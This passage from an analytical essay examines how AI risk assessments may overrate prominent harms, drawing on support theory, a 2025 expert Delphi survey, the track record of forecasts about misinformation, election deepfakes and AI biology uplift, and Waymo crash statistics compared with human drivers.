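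Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to distinguish three explanations. Under the availability explanation, the missing causes don't come to mind. Under the ambiguity explanation, people are unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch they can see, such as a corroded cable under "battery". Under the credibility explanation, people trust whoever drew the tree to have named the important causes. Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed people coming up with causes of a fault.

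Each explanation has a different remedy in an AI review. Readers who trust the list too much need a plain statement that it is incomplete, like the one in Anthropic's February Risk Report. That statement would help little if readers can't think of the missing harms, in which case the review needs to name them. If the categories are ambiguous, they need clearer definitions.

### Why separate judgments can add up to too much

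*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a general account of these results. On this account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Let s(A) be the support for description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

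P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now divide A into two cases, A₁ and A₂, that can't both be true. The theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Psychologists call listing a category's components separately "unpacking". It usually raises the probability people assign to the category, because the components bring to mind evidence that the general label does not.

Suppose an analyst estimates the probability that the next major AI accident will come from deliberate misuse. If misuse has a support of 30 and "something else" has 70, the estimate is 30%. A briefing that lists fraud, hacking and weapons separately might raise the support for misuse to 45, making the estimate 45/115, or 39%. A briefing that instead lists the alternatives, such as software faults and bad medical advice, might raise their support to 105, making the estimate 30/135, or 22%. Listing both sides gives 45/150, which is 30%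 again. A review that describes each way to misuse a model but groups everything else as "other risks" would produce the 39% estimate.

The same rule explains how separate teams can give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose four causes of the next accident are equally plausible, each with a support of 25. Each team thinks carefully about its own cause and lumps the other three together, giving them a combined support of 50 instead of the 75 they would get if listed separately. Each team then estimates the probability of its own cause as 25/(25 + 50), or 33%, and the four estimates add up to 133%.

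Doctors make a similar mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave physicians short descriptions of patients and asked for probabilities of diagnoses and outcomes. The physicians tended to discount possibilities not named in the question. *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* explains why inflated probabilities matter in practice. Doctors who use the threshold approach act when a disease seems likely enough, so overestimates could lead them to treat a patient for several diseases when the patient has only one. An AI developer or regulator that acts whenever a probability passes a threshold could make the same error.

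The inequality has exceptions. Later experiments found that unpacking a category into untypical cases can lower its judged probability, apparently because people then think about weak examples instead of the strong ones the general label suggests. A review that illustrated cyberattacks with a few odd cases could make them seem less likely. The theory also implies that the judged probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. So nobody can correct an AI risk estimate by subtracting a standard percentage for unpacking.

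### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by Alexander Saeri and colleagues, ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, and experts judged each risk separately, rating only those in which they had claimed expertise. The number of qualified raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

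For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The points at the top level were that expert's probability of a catastrophe within five years. If companies and governments took no AI-specific precautions beyond their existing ones, the average probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, all 24 still came out above 5%. These are the figures for the five risks with the highest average severity:

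| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | above 5% |

Harms that counted as "catastrophic" in this study included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a blackout across several countries, and the collapse of democracy worldwide. The first two are equally bad only if each death is valued at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because estimates of current damage already exceeded that. A 10% chance of catastrophe in this study could therefore be mostly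 a chance of large financial losses.

The experts may also have answered different questions. One who rated unequal performance across groups asked whether the study meant "absolute harm" or harm compared with the situation without AI. The expert's example was a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups, who then miss out on transplants. The expert suggested that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover, dropping the formula might save few of them. The expert also asked whether one company's gains should cancel out another's losses. The study did not ask experts to estimate AI's benefits, so its results don't show what they think the net effect on welfare will be.

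### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The separate estimates look much more alarming in combination. Suppose the catastrophes are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely. If 18 risks have a 10% chance each and the remaining six have 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%.

Because the 10% and 5% are minimum values, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 89% or more if the catastrophes are independent. If they overlap completely, so that none happens without the most likely one, the chance is 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities.

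The 24 probabilities add up to well over 200%, which is consistent because several of the catastrophes could happen in the same five years.

Complete independence is implausible because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers would do harm mostly by causing another disaster on the list.

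Complete overlap is hard to believe too. The five probabilities in the table add up to 0.9, the other 13 risks at or above 10% contribute at least 1.3, and the last six at least 0.3. The experts' figures therefore imply that, on average, at least 2.5 of the 24 risks would become catastrophic by 2030, however much they overlap. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, a catastrophe would have to involve about 12 of those risks on average. Environmental harm and toxic content, for instance, seem unlikely to become catastrophic together.

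Between the extremes, the answer depends on how the risks cluster. Suppose they form five independent groups with complete overlap inside each group, and the most likely risk in each has a chance of 21.5%, 18%, 12.8%, 10% and 10%, respectively. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 55%.

Disagreement among the experts lowers the figure further. If half of them give each of 18 independent risks a 20% chance of catastrophe and the other half give every risk zero, the average for each risk is 10%. Combining those averages gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the worried half would put the overall chance at 98% and the others at zero, so their average answer would be 49%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, so this effect could be large in their data.

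They also warn against reading the results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask for that joint probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. The 89% figure assumes independence, so it does not show that the experts contradicted themselves.

### Concern and severity

The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and for this question everyone saw all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Nearly three-quarters of the experts didn't choose even the top risk, so the panel wasn't fixed on one harm. But only nine of its members worked at frontier AI companies, whose staff write the system cards and risk reports, and those teams may be more uniform.

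Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency, ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be prominent in that expert's mind, or that experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale covered ten areas of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but loneliness and loss of skill were not among them.

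If prominence explains the gap between the two rankings, the gap is the study's best sign of focalism, and the overrated harm is a familiar one that people see around them rather than a catastrophe. The scale could instead explain the gap, in which case the severity ranking is too low and the concern is justified. The two rankings also came from different groups of people, which alone could produce a gap.

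### Comparison with a forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, produced far lower numbers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about half of the 170 participants were experts in those risks, and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group, and then debated in mixed groups, where they could revise their forecasts again.

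According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 2,000 times as high, but the tournament defined "catastrophe" as something much worse, the deaths of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years.

The difference in definition could account for the whole gap. If a disaster with ten times the deaths is ten times less likely, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths corresponds to a 0.027% chance of 800 million. That is within the range of 0.01% to 0.35% that Saeri and colleagues report for 2030 forecasts from such tournaments. The scaling assumption is only an illustration, and the Delphi threshold also counted financial and political harm, so the chance of a million deaths would be lower than 21.5%. But we can't conclude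 from the raw comparison that the Delphi experts exaggerated.

Comparing the two groups within the tournament avoids that difficulty, because both groups answered the same questions. The experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The superforecasters put the chance of any AI catastrophe by then at 2.13%, including ones most people would survive. They considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely, at 4%, although they ranked AI well above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction.

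Debate barely narrowed the disagreement. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Those who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This is some reason to suspect the high estimates were too high, but predicting a group's answers is a different skill from predicting whether AI will kill 800 million people.

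Some of the disagreement may be about how fast AI will improve. When the superforecasters assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. Their low estimates therefore partly reflected doubt that such AI would arrive, and should not be taken as their view of the systems that exist in 2026.

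### Whether the experts overstate the risks

The Delphi estimates could be too high, and the fault-tree experiments suggest one reason. The catastrophic level was one of five, so an expert with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly and give it 20%. An expert who believed the chance was 2%, but moved a quarter of the way towards an even spread, would answer 6.5%. A shift of that size could lift even very unlikely catastrophes above 5%, the threshold that all 24 risks passed. The study used the same five levels throughout, so we can't tell from its data whether this happened. Researchers could test for it by giving some experts a scale with more levels below the catastrophic one.

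The choice of experts could also have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email and referral, and 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form and may have been more worried than their colleagues. Experts rated only the harms they work on, much like the separate teams that group all other risks together.

Yet an unusually worried panel may be well informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, in which case experts outside the panel are too relaxed. Or worried people may be the ones who study the risks, in which case the panel's concern is weaker evidence of danger.

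Unpacking can correct an estimate as well as inflate one. Support theory predicts that people will give higher probabilities to a detailed list than to a general label, but it doesn't establish which probability is right. Slovic and colleagues give examples of experts who were overconfident because they missed ways for a system to fail. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, cables for several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Engineers who assumed the five would fail independently would have judged losing all of them nearly impossible.

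A direct test would randomly split a panel of AI experts into two halves. One half would estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the other would estimate the chance of each risk separately and how the risks overlap. If the separate estimates implied a much higher total, that would show the experts' judgments depended on how the researchers divided the question. It would not show which total was closer to the truth.

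## How forecasts of prominent AI harms compare with what happened

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to check. People feared that language models would flood the internet with false news, that deepfakes would disrupt elections and that chatbots would help novices make biological weapons. So far, less harm has appeared than many of them expected, which fits the claim that assessors overrate prominent harms. But over the same years, forecasters repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do. A harm can also fail to appear because somebody prevented it.

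### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose, and withheld the largest version. A main reason, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, was the model's potential to generate misinformation. OpenAI also named impersonation, abusive posts and spam as risks. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

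From then on anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI's restrictions can't explain why no flood of false news followed. Meta's much more powerful LLaMA prompted the same fear in 2023. After the 2024 elections, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight essay that they had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion attributed to LLaMA or any other language model.

OpenAI's precaution was not quite a forecast, because the company gave no probability and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Someone who put the chance of a flood at 5% could sensibly have delayed the release for nine months, and the absence of a flood would not prove that estimate wrong.

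A small part of the misuse OpenAI described in 2019 did occur, but seven years later and with far stronger models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories. Legitimate outlets published some of this work, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

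### Deepfakes and elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said AI was amplifying it. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, quotes other predictions from 2023 and 2024, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. These statements include no threshold for how much disruption would have proved them right, so nobody can score them precisely.

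Several groups did count cases. Kapoor and Narayanan analysed a database kept by the magazine WIRED, and their essay and PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) report other counts:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WIRED | Known uses of AI in 2024 elections worldwide | 78, of which 39 were not meant to deceive |
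| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes related to 2024 elections worldwide | 133 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI content in the British, French and EU elections | 27 |
| News Literacy Project | Examples of misinformation about the US presidential election | Nearly 1,000, of which 6% involved generative AI |

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars, so AI added little marginal risk. But the counts miss anything that circulated privately or that nobody recognised as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan were also evaluating their own forecast, because they had predicted that there would be no "misinformation apocalypse".

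Sources also disagree about why so little happened. *Don't Panic Yet* stresses how hard it is to persuade voters of anything. PetaPixel argues that the fakes were not yet realistic enough, which would make the forecasts early rather than wrong. A third explanation is deterrence. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. The consultant then faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* notes that nobody repeated the tactic. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, partly to limit legal and reputational risks.

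The American midterms of November 2026 offer a partial test of these explanations. Experts quoted in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) worried that deepfakes would fill the campaign, and The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the warning a month before the vote. These warnings were right about the volume. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, which sponsors had spent about $20 million on. By early September, the project had found 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending, and 69% of the ads carried no disclaimer. In October, Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported a total of $137 million. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million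 promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the final figure at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle.

AI-generated political ads don't seem to have had much effect on the election results. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of them, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the ads failed to sway voters, although Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use them.

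An election result alone is weak evidence of whether ads worked, because the losing side might have lost by more without them. Field experiments are better evidence. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in American general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. These experiments tested ordinary campaigning, so AI ads would have to be much more persuasive to have a substantial effect.

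Among these forecasts, the ones about election deepfakes are the clearest case of something like focalism. People who imagined a convincing deepfake seem to have neglected the other things that determine how someone votes, such as party loyalty, much as the football fans forgot about the rest of their week.

Hungary's 2026 election shows why the wording of a forecast matters. The ruling party, Fidesz, used AI-generated videos more heavily than any party in the EU had before, but it lost. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,000 adults in which 37% of those who had encountered deepfake videos said manipulated content had fooled them at some point. A forecast that deepfakes would deceive many voters was therefore correct, but not one that they would win Fidesz the election. Krekó and colleagues partly credit Fidesz's failure to people who warned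 voters in advance about manipulation.

### Biological misuse

Nobody has reported an epidemic that AI helped to cause, but the forecast risk was so low that this doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Even at the higher rate, the chance of no such epidemic in ten years would be 86%.

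Researchers can learn more by testing one step toward the harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks related to making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

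Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had collected predictions before the results were in. These are the median forecasts of how many people would complete the core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
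| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to finish, and four did. They also overestimated the group without AI, so some of their error was about laboratory work and unrelated to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments, so the mistake may not be limited to frightening subjects.

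People with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. The forecasters' medians imply a ratio of about 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), which lies inside that range. The success rates they predicted were clearly too high, but the trial can't rule out the relative advantage they expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

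Most of the secondary results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), although one significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

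Tests on paper and on computers showed a much larger benefit from AI than the laboratory trial did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. A company that relied on such tests would see a large danger, but the laboratory trial suggests that much of the advantage disappears when people have to do the work by hand.

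Both studies used models from 2025, and 2026 models are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and within a year Anthropic had concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could help weapon-makers in ways nothing else could. The forecasters changed their estimates only slightly after seeing the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

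### Software flaws

The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of software security flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploited about doubled, from under 700 to roughly 1,400. The steady share is therefore not evidence that fears of AI-assisted hacking were exaggerated.

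The damage may not have doubled. The number of people a flaw exposes ranges from almost none to millions, and the software's maker can fix a flaw that AI finds first. But attackers have had little time to exploit the most recently found flaws, so the 2026 figure could still rise.

### Where forecasters expected too little

Forecasts of AI capabilities, by contrast, have often been too low. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's later scoring. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

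The institute's biology experts also underestimated how soon models would gain one of the abilities they considered. Most did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. By their own estimates, the risk was therefore already moving from 0.3% towards 1.5% while they thought the change was years away. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters had overestimated AI's usefulness in the laboratory, but they also say that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that safety measures fall behind when capabilities arrive sooner than experts expect.

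Some harms also got little attention beforehand. OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses didn't include emotional dependence on a chatbot, a harm that later led to lawsuits. Public debate about deepfakes was largely about politics, but 96% of the deepfake videos that the security firm Deeptrace counted in 2019 were nonconsensual pornography. Anyone who checked only the election forecasts would conclude that people had worried too much about deepfakes, even though pornographic deepfakes had already harmed many women.

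The two records are compatible because a forecast of harm combines several judgments. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that AI will gain some ability and a 40% chance that harm will follow if it does. Their forecast of the harm is 8%. If the true figures are 80% and 10%, the correct forecast is also 8%, because the two errors cancel out. Correcting only the first estimate would raise the forecast to 32%, and correcting only the second would lower it to 2%, so either correction alone would make the forecast wrong by a factor of four. A reviewer who has learned from the elections to discount warnings could correct only the second estimate and make the forecast too low.

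### Prevented, late or overrated

A forecast of harm can be sound even if the harm hasn't happened. Precautions may have prevented it, it may still be coming, or it may have had a real but small chance of happening, as with the 0.3% estimate for an epidemic. People tend to conclude instead that the forecaster exaggerated.

The Brier score, the usual way to score forecasts, can give a useful warning a poor score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst warns of a 40% risk, officials respond with precautions that cut it to 10%, and nothing happens. The analyst scores 0.16, while a colleague who said 10% from the start scores 0.01. The analyst was right about the original risk, and the colleague's forecast became accurate only because officials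 acted on the analyst's warning instead.

To avoid this, forecasters could give two probabilities, one with the precautions and one without. To test both, researchers would need cases with and without the precautions. For example, they could warn voters about deepfakes in ten randomly chosen regions but not in ten others. If a hoax took hold in one of the warned regions and four of the others, that would support the analyst's 40% forecast and suggest that the warning worked.

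Nobody can run that experiment with epidemics. Instead, researchers can break the forecast into steps and record whether the ability arrived, whether anyone tried to misuse it, what stopped them and how much damage they did. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| If the harm was | Researchers should find |
| --- | --- |
| Prevented | Attempts that safeguards stopped, and more harm where safeguards were weak |
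| Late | An ability or use that arrived after the forecast date, with harm growing as it spread |
| Overrated | Wide use and weak safeguards, but little harm |

GPT-2 fits the last row, since the full model was freely available and little happened. The claim that AI ads would decide elections increasingly fits it too. In 2026 the ads were common and mostly undisclosed, and no federal rule required a disclaimer. Deterrence may still have limited the most deceptive fakes, such as another robocall.

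Biology doesn't yet fit any row of the table. The trial is evidence that safeguards weren't the only thing holding novices back in 2025, because its participants faced none. It doesn't measure what a skilled attacker could do with a 2026 model, and companies publish too little about the attempts they block for outsiders to judge how much harm that prevents.

These cases can't show how often AI warnings in general are wrong, because they are famous, and people remember dramatic predictions that fail more easily than dull ones that come true. A fair record would start with forecasts collected before anyone knew the outcomes, including forecasts that a harm would stay small. Parry and colleagues collected such forecasts for one trial. They also asked people how future results would change their estimates. If AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate of the outbreak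 risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

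## Prominent AI harms measured against total effects

Driverless cars, chatbots and data centres are each known for one harm: crashes, suicides and water shortages respectively. These harms have already happened or can be measured, unlike an epidemic planned with a model's help, so researchers can compare them with the systems' other effects. A fair comparison needs a denominator, such as miles driven or number of users, and a stated alternative, such as a human driver. The data are by far the best for driverless cars.

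### A dragged pedestrian and a freeway ban

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the company had not at first told officials about the dragging. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme the following year.

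In November 2026 the same department barred Waymo's robotaxis from driverless operation on freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Days after the ban it issued two safety recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

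The ban looks like focalism, since officials acted on a few incidents in which nobody was hurt, but there was also good evidence that the problem would continue. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones in May, and they went on doing so after the company's corrections. At freeway speed, a car that does this could kill a road worker. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, had warned in July against judging these cars by "a single viral video, isolated incident, or perception of a lack of safety", as Smart Cities Dive reported. But the crash rates he wanted people to use come from surface streets, and the ban covers only freeways. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

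### Crashes per mile

Companies have had to report very minor contacts involving driverless cars, such as a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report even crashes that injure someone, so raw counts are misleading. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and 64 of those 159 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

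Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, and human drivers drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Waymo's own data page, *Safety Impact*, has newer figures for 271 million miles up to June 2026. Both human benchmarks exclude freeways.

| Crash involvements per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
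| IIHS, crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, crashes with an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The IIHS rates can be turned into a number of crashes avoided. The difference in injury crashes is 1.49 − 0.28 = 1.21 per million miles, so over 50 million miles

1.21 × 50 ≈ 60 fewer injury crashes.

At the human rate there would have been about 74 crashes, but there were 14. The observed rate was 0.19 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), which implies that about 51 to 66 crashes were avoided.

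That range covers only chance variation, and the choice of method matters more. If the IIHS rates applied to all 271 million miles, Waymo would have avoided about 330 injury crashes. Waymo's own estimate is 841. The company raises the human rate to allow for unreported injuries, gives more weight to the riskier districts where its cars do most of their driving, and counts any alleged injury in its own cars' crashes. Both calculations favour Waymo by a wide margin, but anyone quoting a number of injuries prevented should say which baseline it uses. In a September post, Waymo also turns the 841 crashes into "at least 841 people" spared injury by assuming at least one injured person per crash.

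Some of the reduction comes from empty cars rather than better driving. The Waymo car was empty in about half of its police-reportable crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from every operator that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was injured in 14% of those involving an empty driverless car, 44% of those involving an occupied one and 66% of those involving a human driver. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Empty trips also add traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury rate per mile with a passenger would be 0.56, still 62% below the human figure.

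The data give little support to another possible criticism, that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other people to hit them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo cars were also rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, though that difference could be chance.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easy to beat. *Safety Impact* defends the average as the right measure of the effect on present-day traffic, but the alternative to a driverless car could also be a safer human-driven car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that Waymo collaborated on, which examined insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers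 of the newest cars, so the age of human-driven cars doesn't explain the gap.

The IIHS data are too limited to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance, and at that rate there is a one in three chance of seeing none. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes to draw a conclusion.

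A death involving a driverless car may not be evidence that the car is unsafe. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Crash rates for driverless and human-driven cars both include such cases, but a news story about one death gives no rates to compare. Incident databases don't provide a reliable comparison either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles but warns against comparing this with human crash rates, because the incidents include near-misses and come from several places, while the miles are only from California.

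This evidence does not show that Cruise was safe, because the company did not publish its mileage in a usable form. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, and they caution that the results may not apply to other companies. It is therefore unknown whether California's suspension of Cruise prevented more injuries than it caused. Waymo's record may also change over time. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, on how hard it is to judge a system whose software keeps changing.

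The crash data are direct evidence about part of the total effect of driverless cars, but only indirect evidence about focalism, because testing for it would also require knowing how dangerous regulators or the public believed the cars to be. The data also leave out other effects, such as lost driving jobs and greater independence for blind passengers.

### The price of waiting

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled what happens if fear of crashes delays driverless cars, using 500 possible futures. In one, Americans could buy driverless cars in 2020 that were 10% safer than the average driver. The cars became about 90% safer by 2035 and accounted for 80% of all miles driven 40 years after their launch. By 2070 they had saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators held the cars back until they were nearly perfect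 in 2040, and the cars had saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Earlier introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures.

Several of the assumptions behind the first future have proved wrong. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and the driverless cars on American roads today are mostly company-run taxis in selected cities. Those taxis are much more than 10% safer, at least on surface streets. Most important, the model favored an early start partly because it assumed cars would learn from wide use, and Kalra and Groves thought quick improvement implausible without it. Waymo reached its low crash rates with very little use by national standards. Its 271 million total miles are less than 0.01% of the 3.2 trillion that Americans drive in a year.

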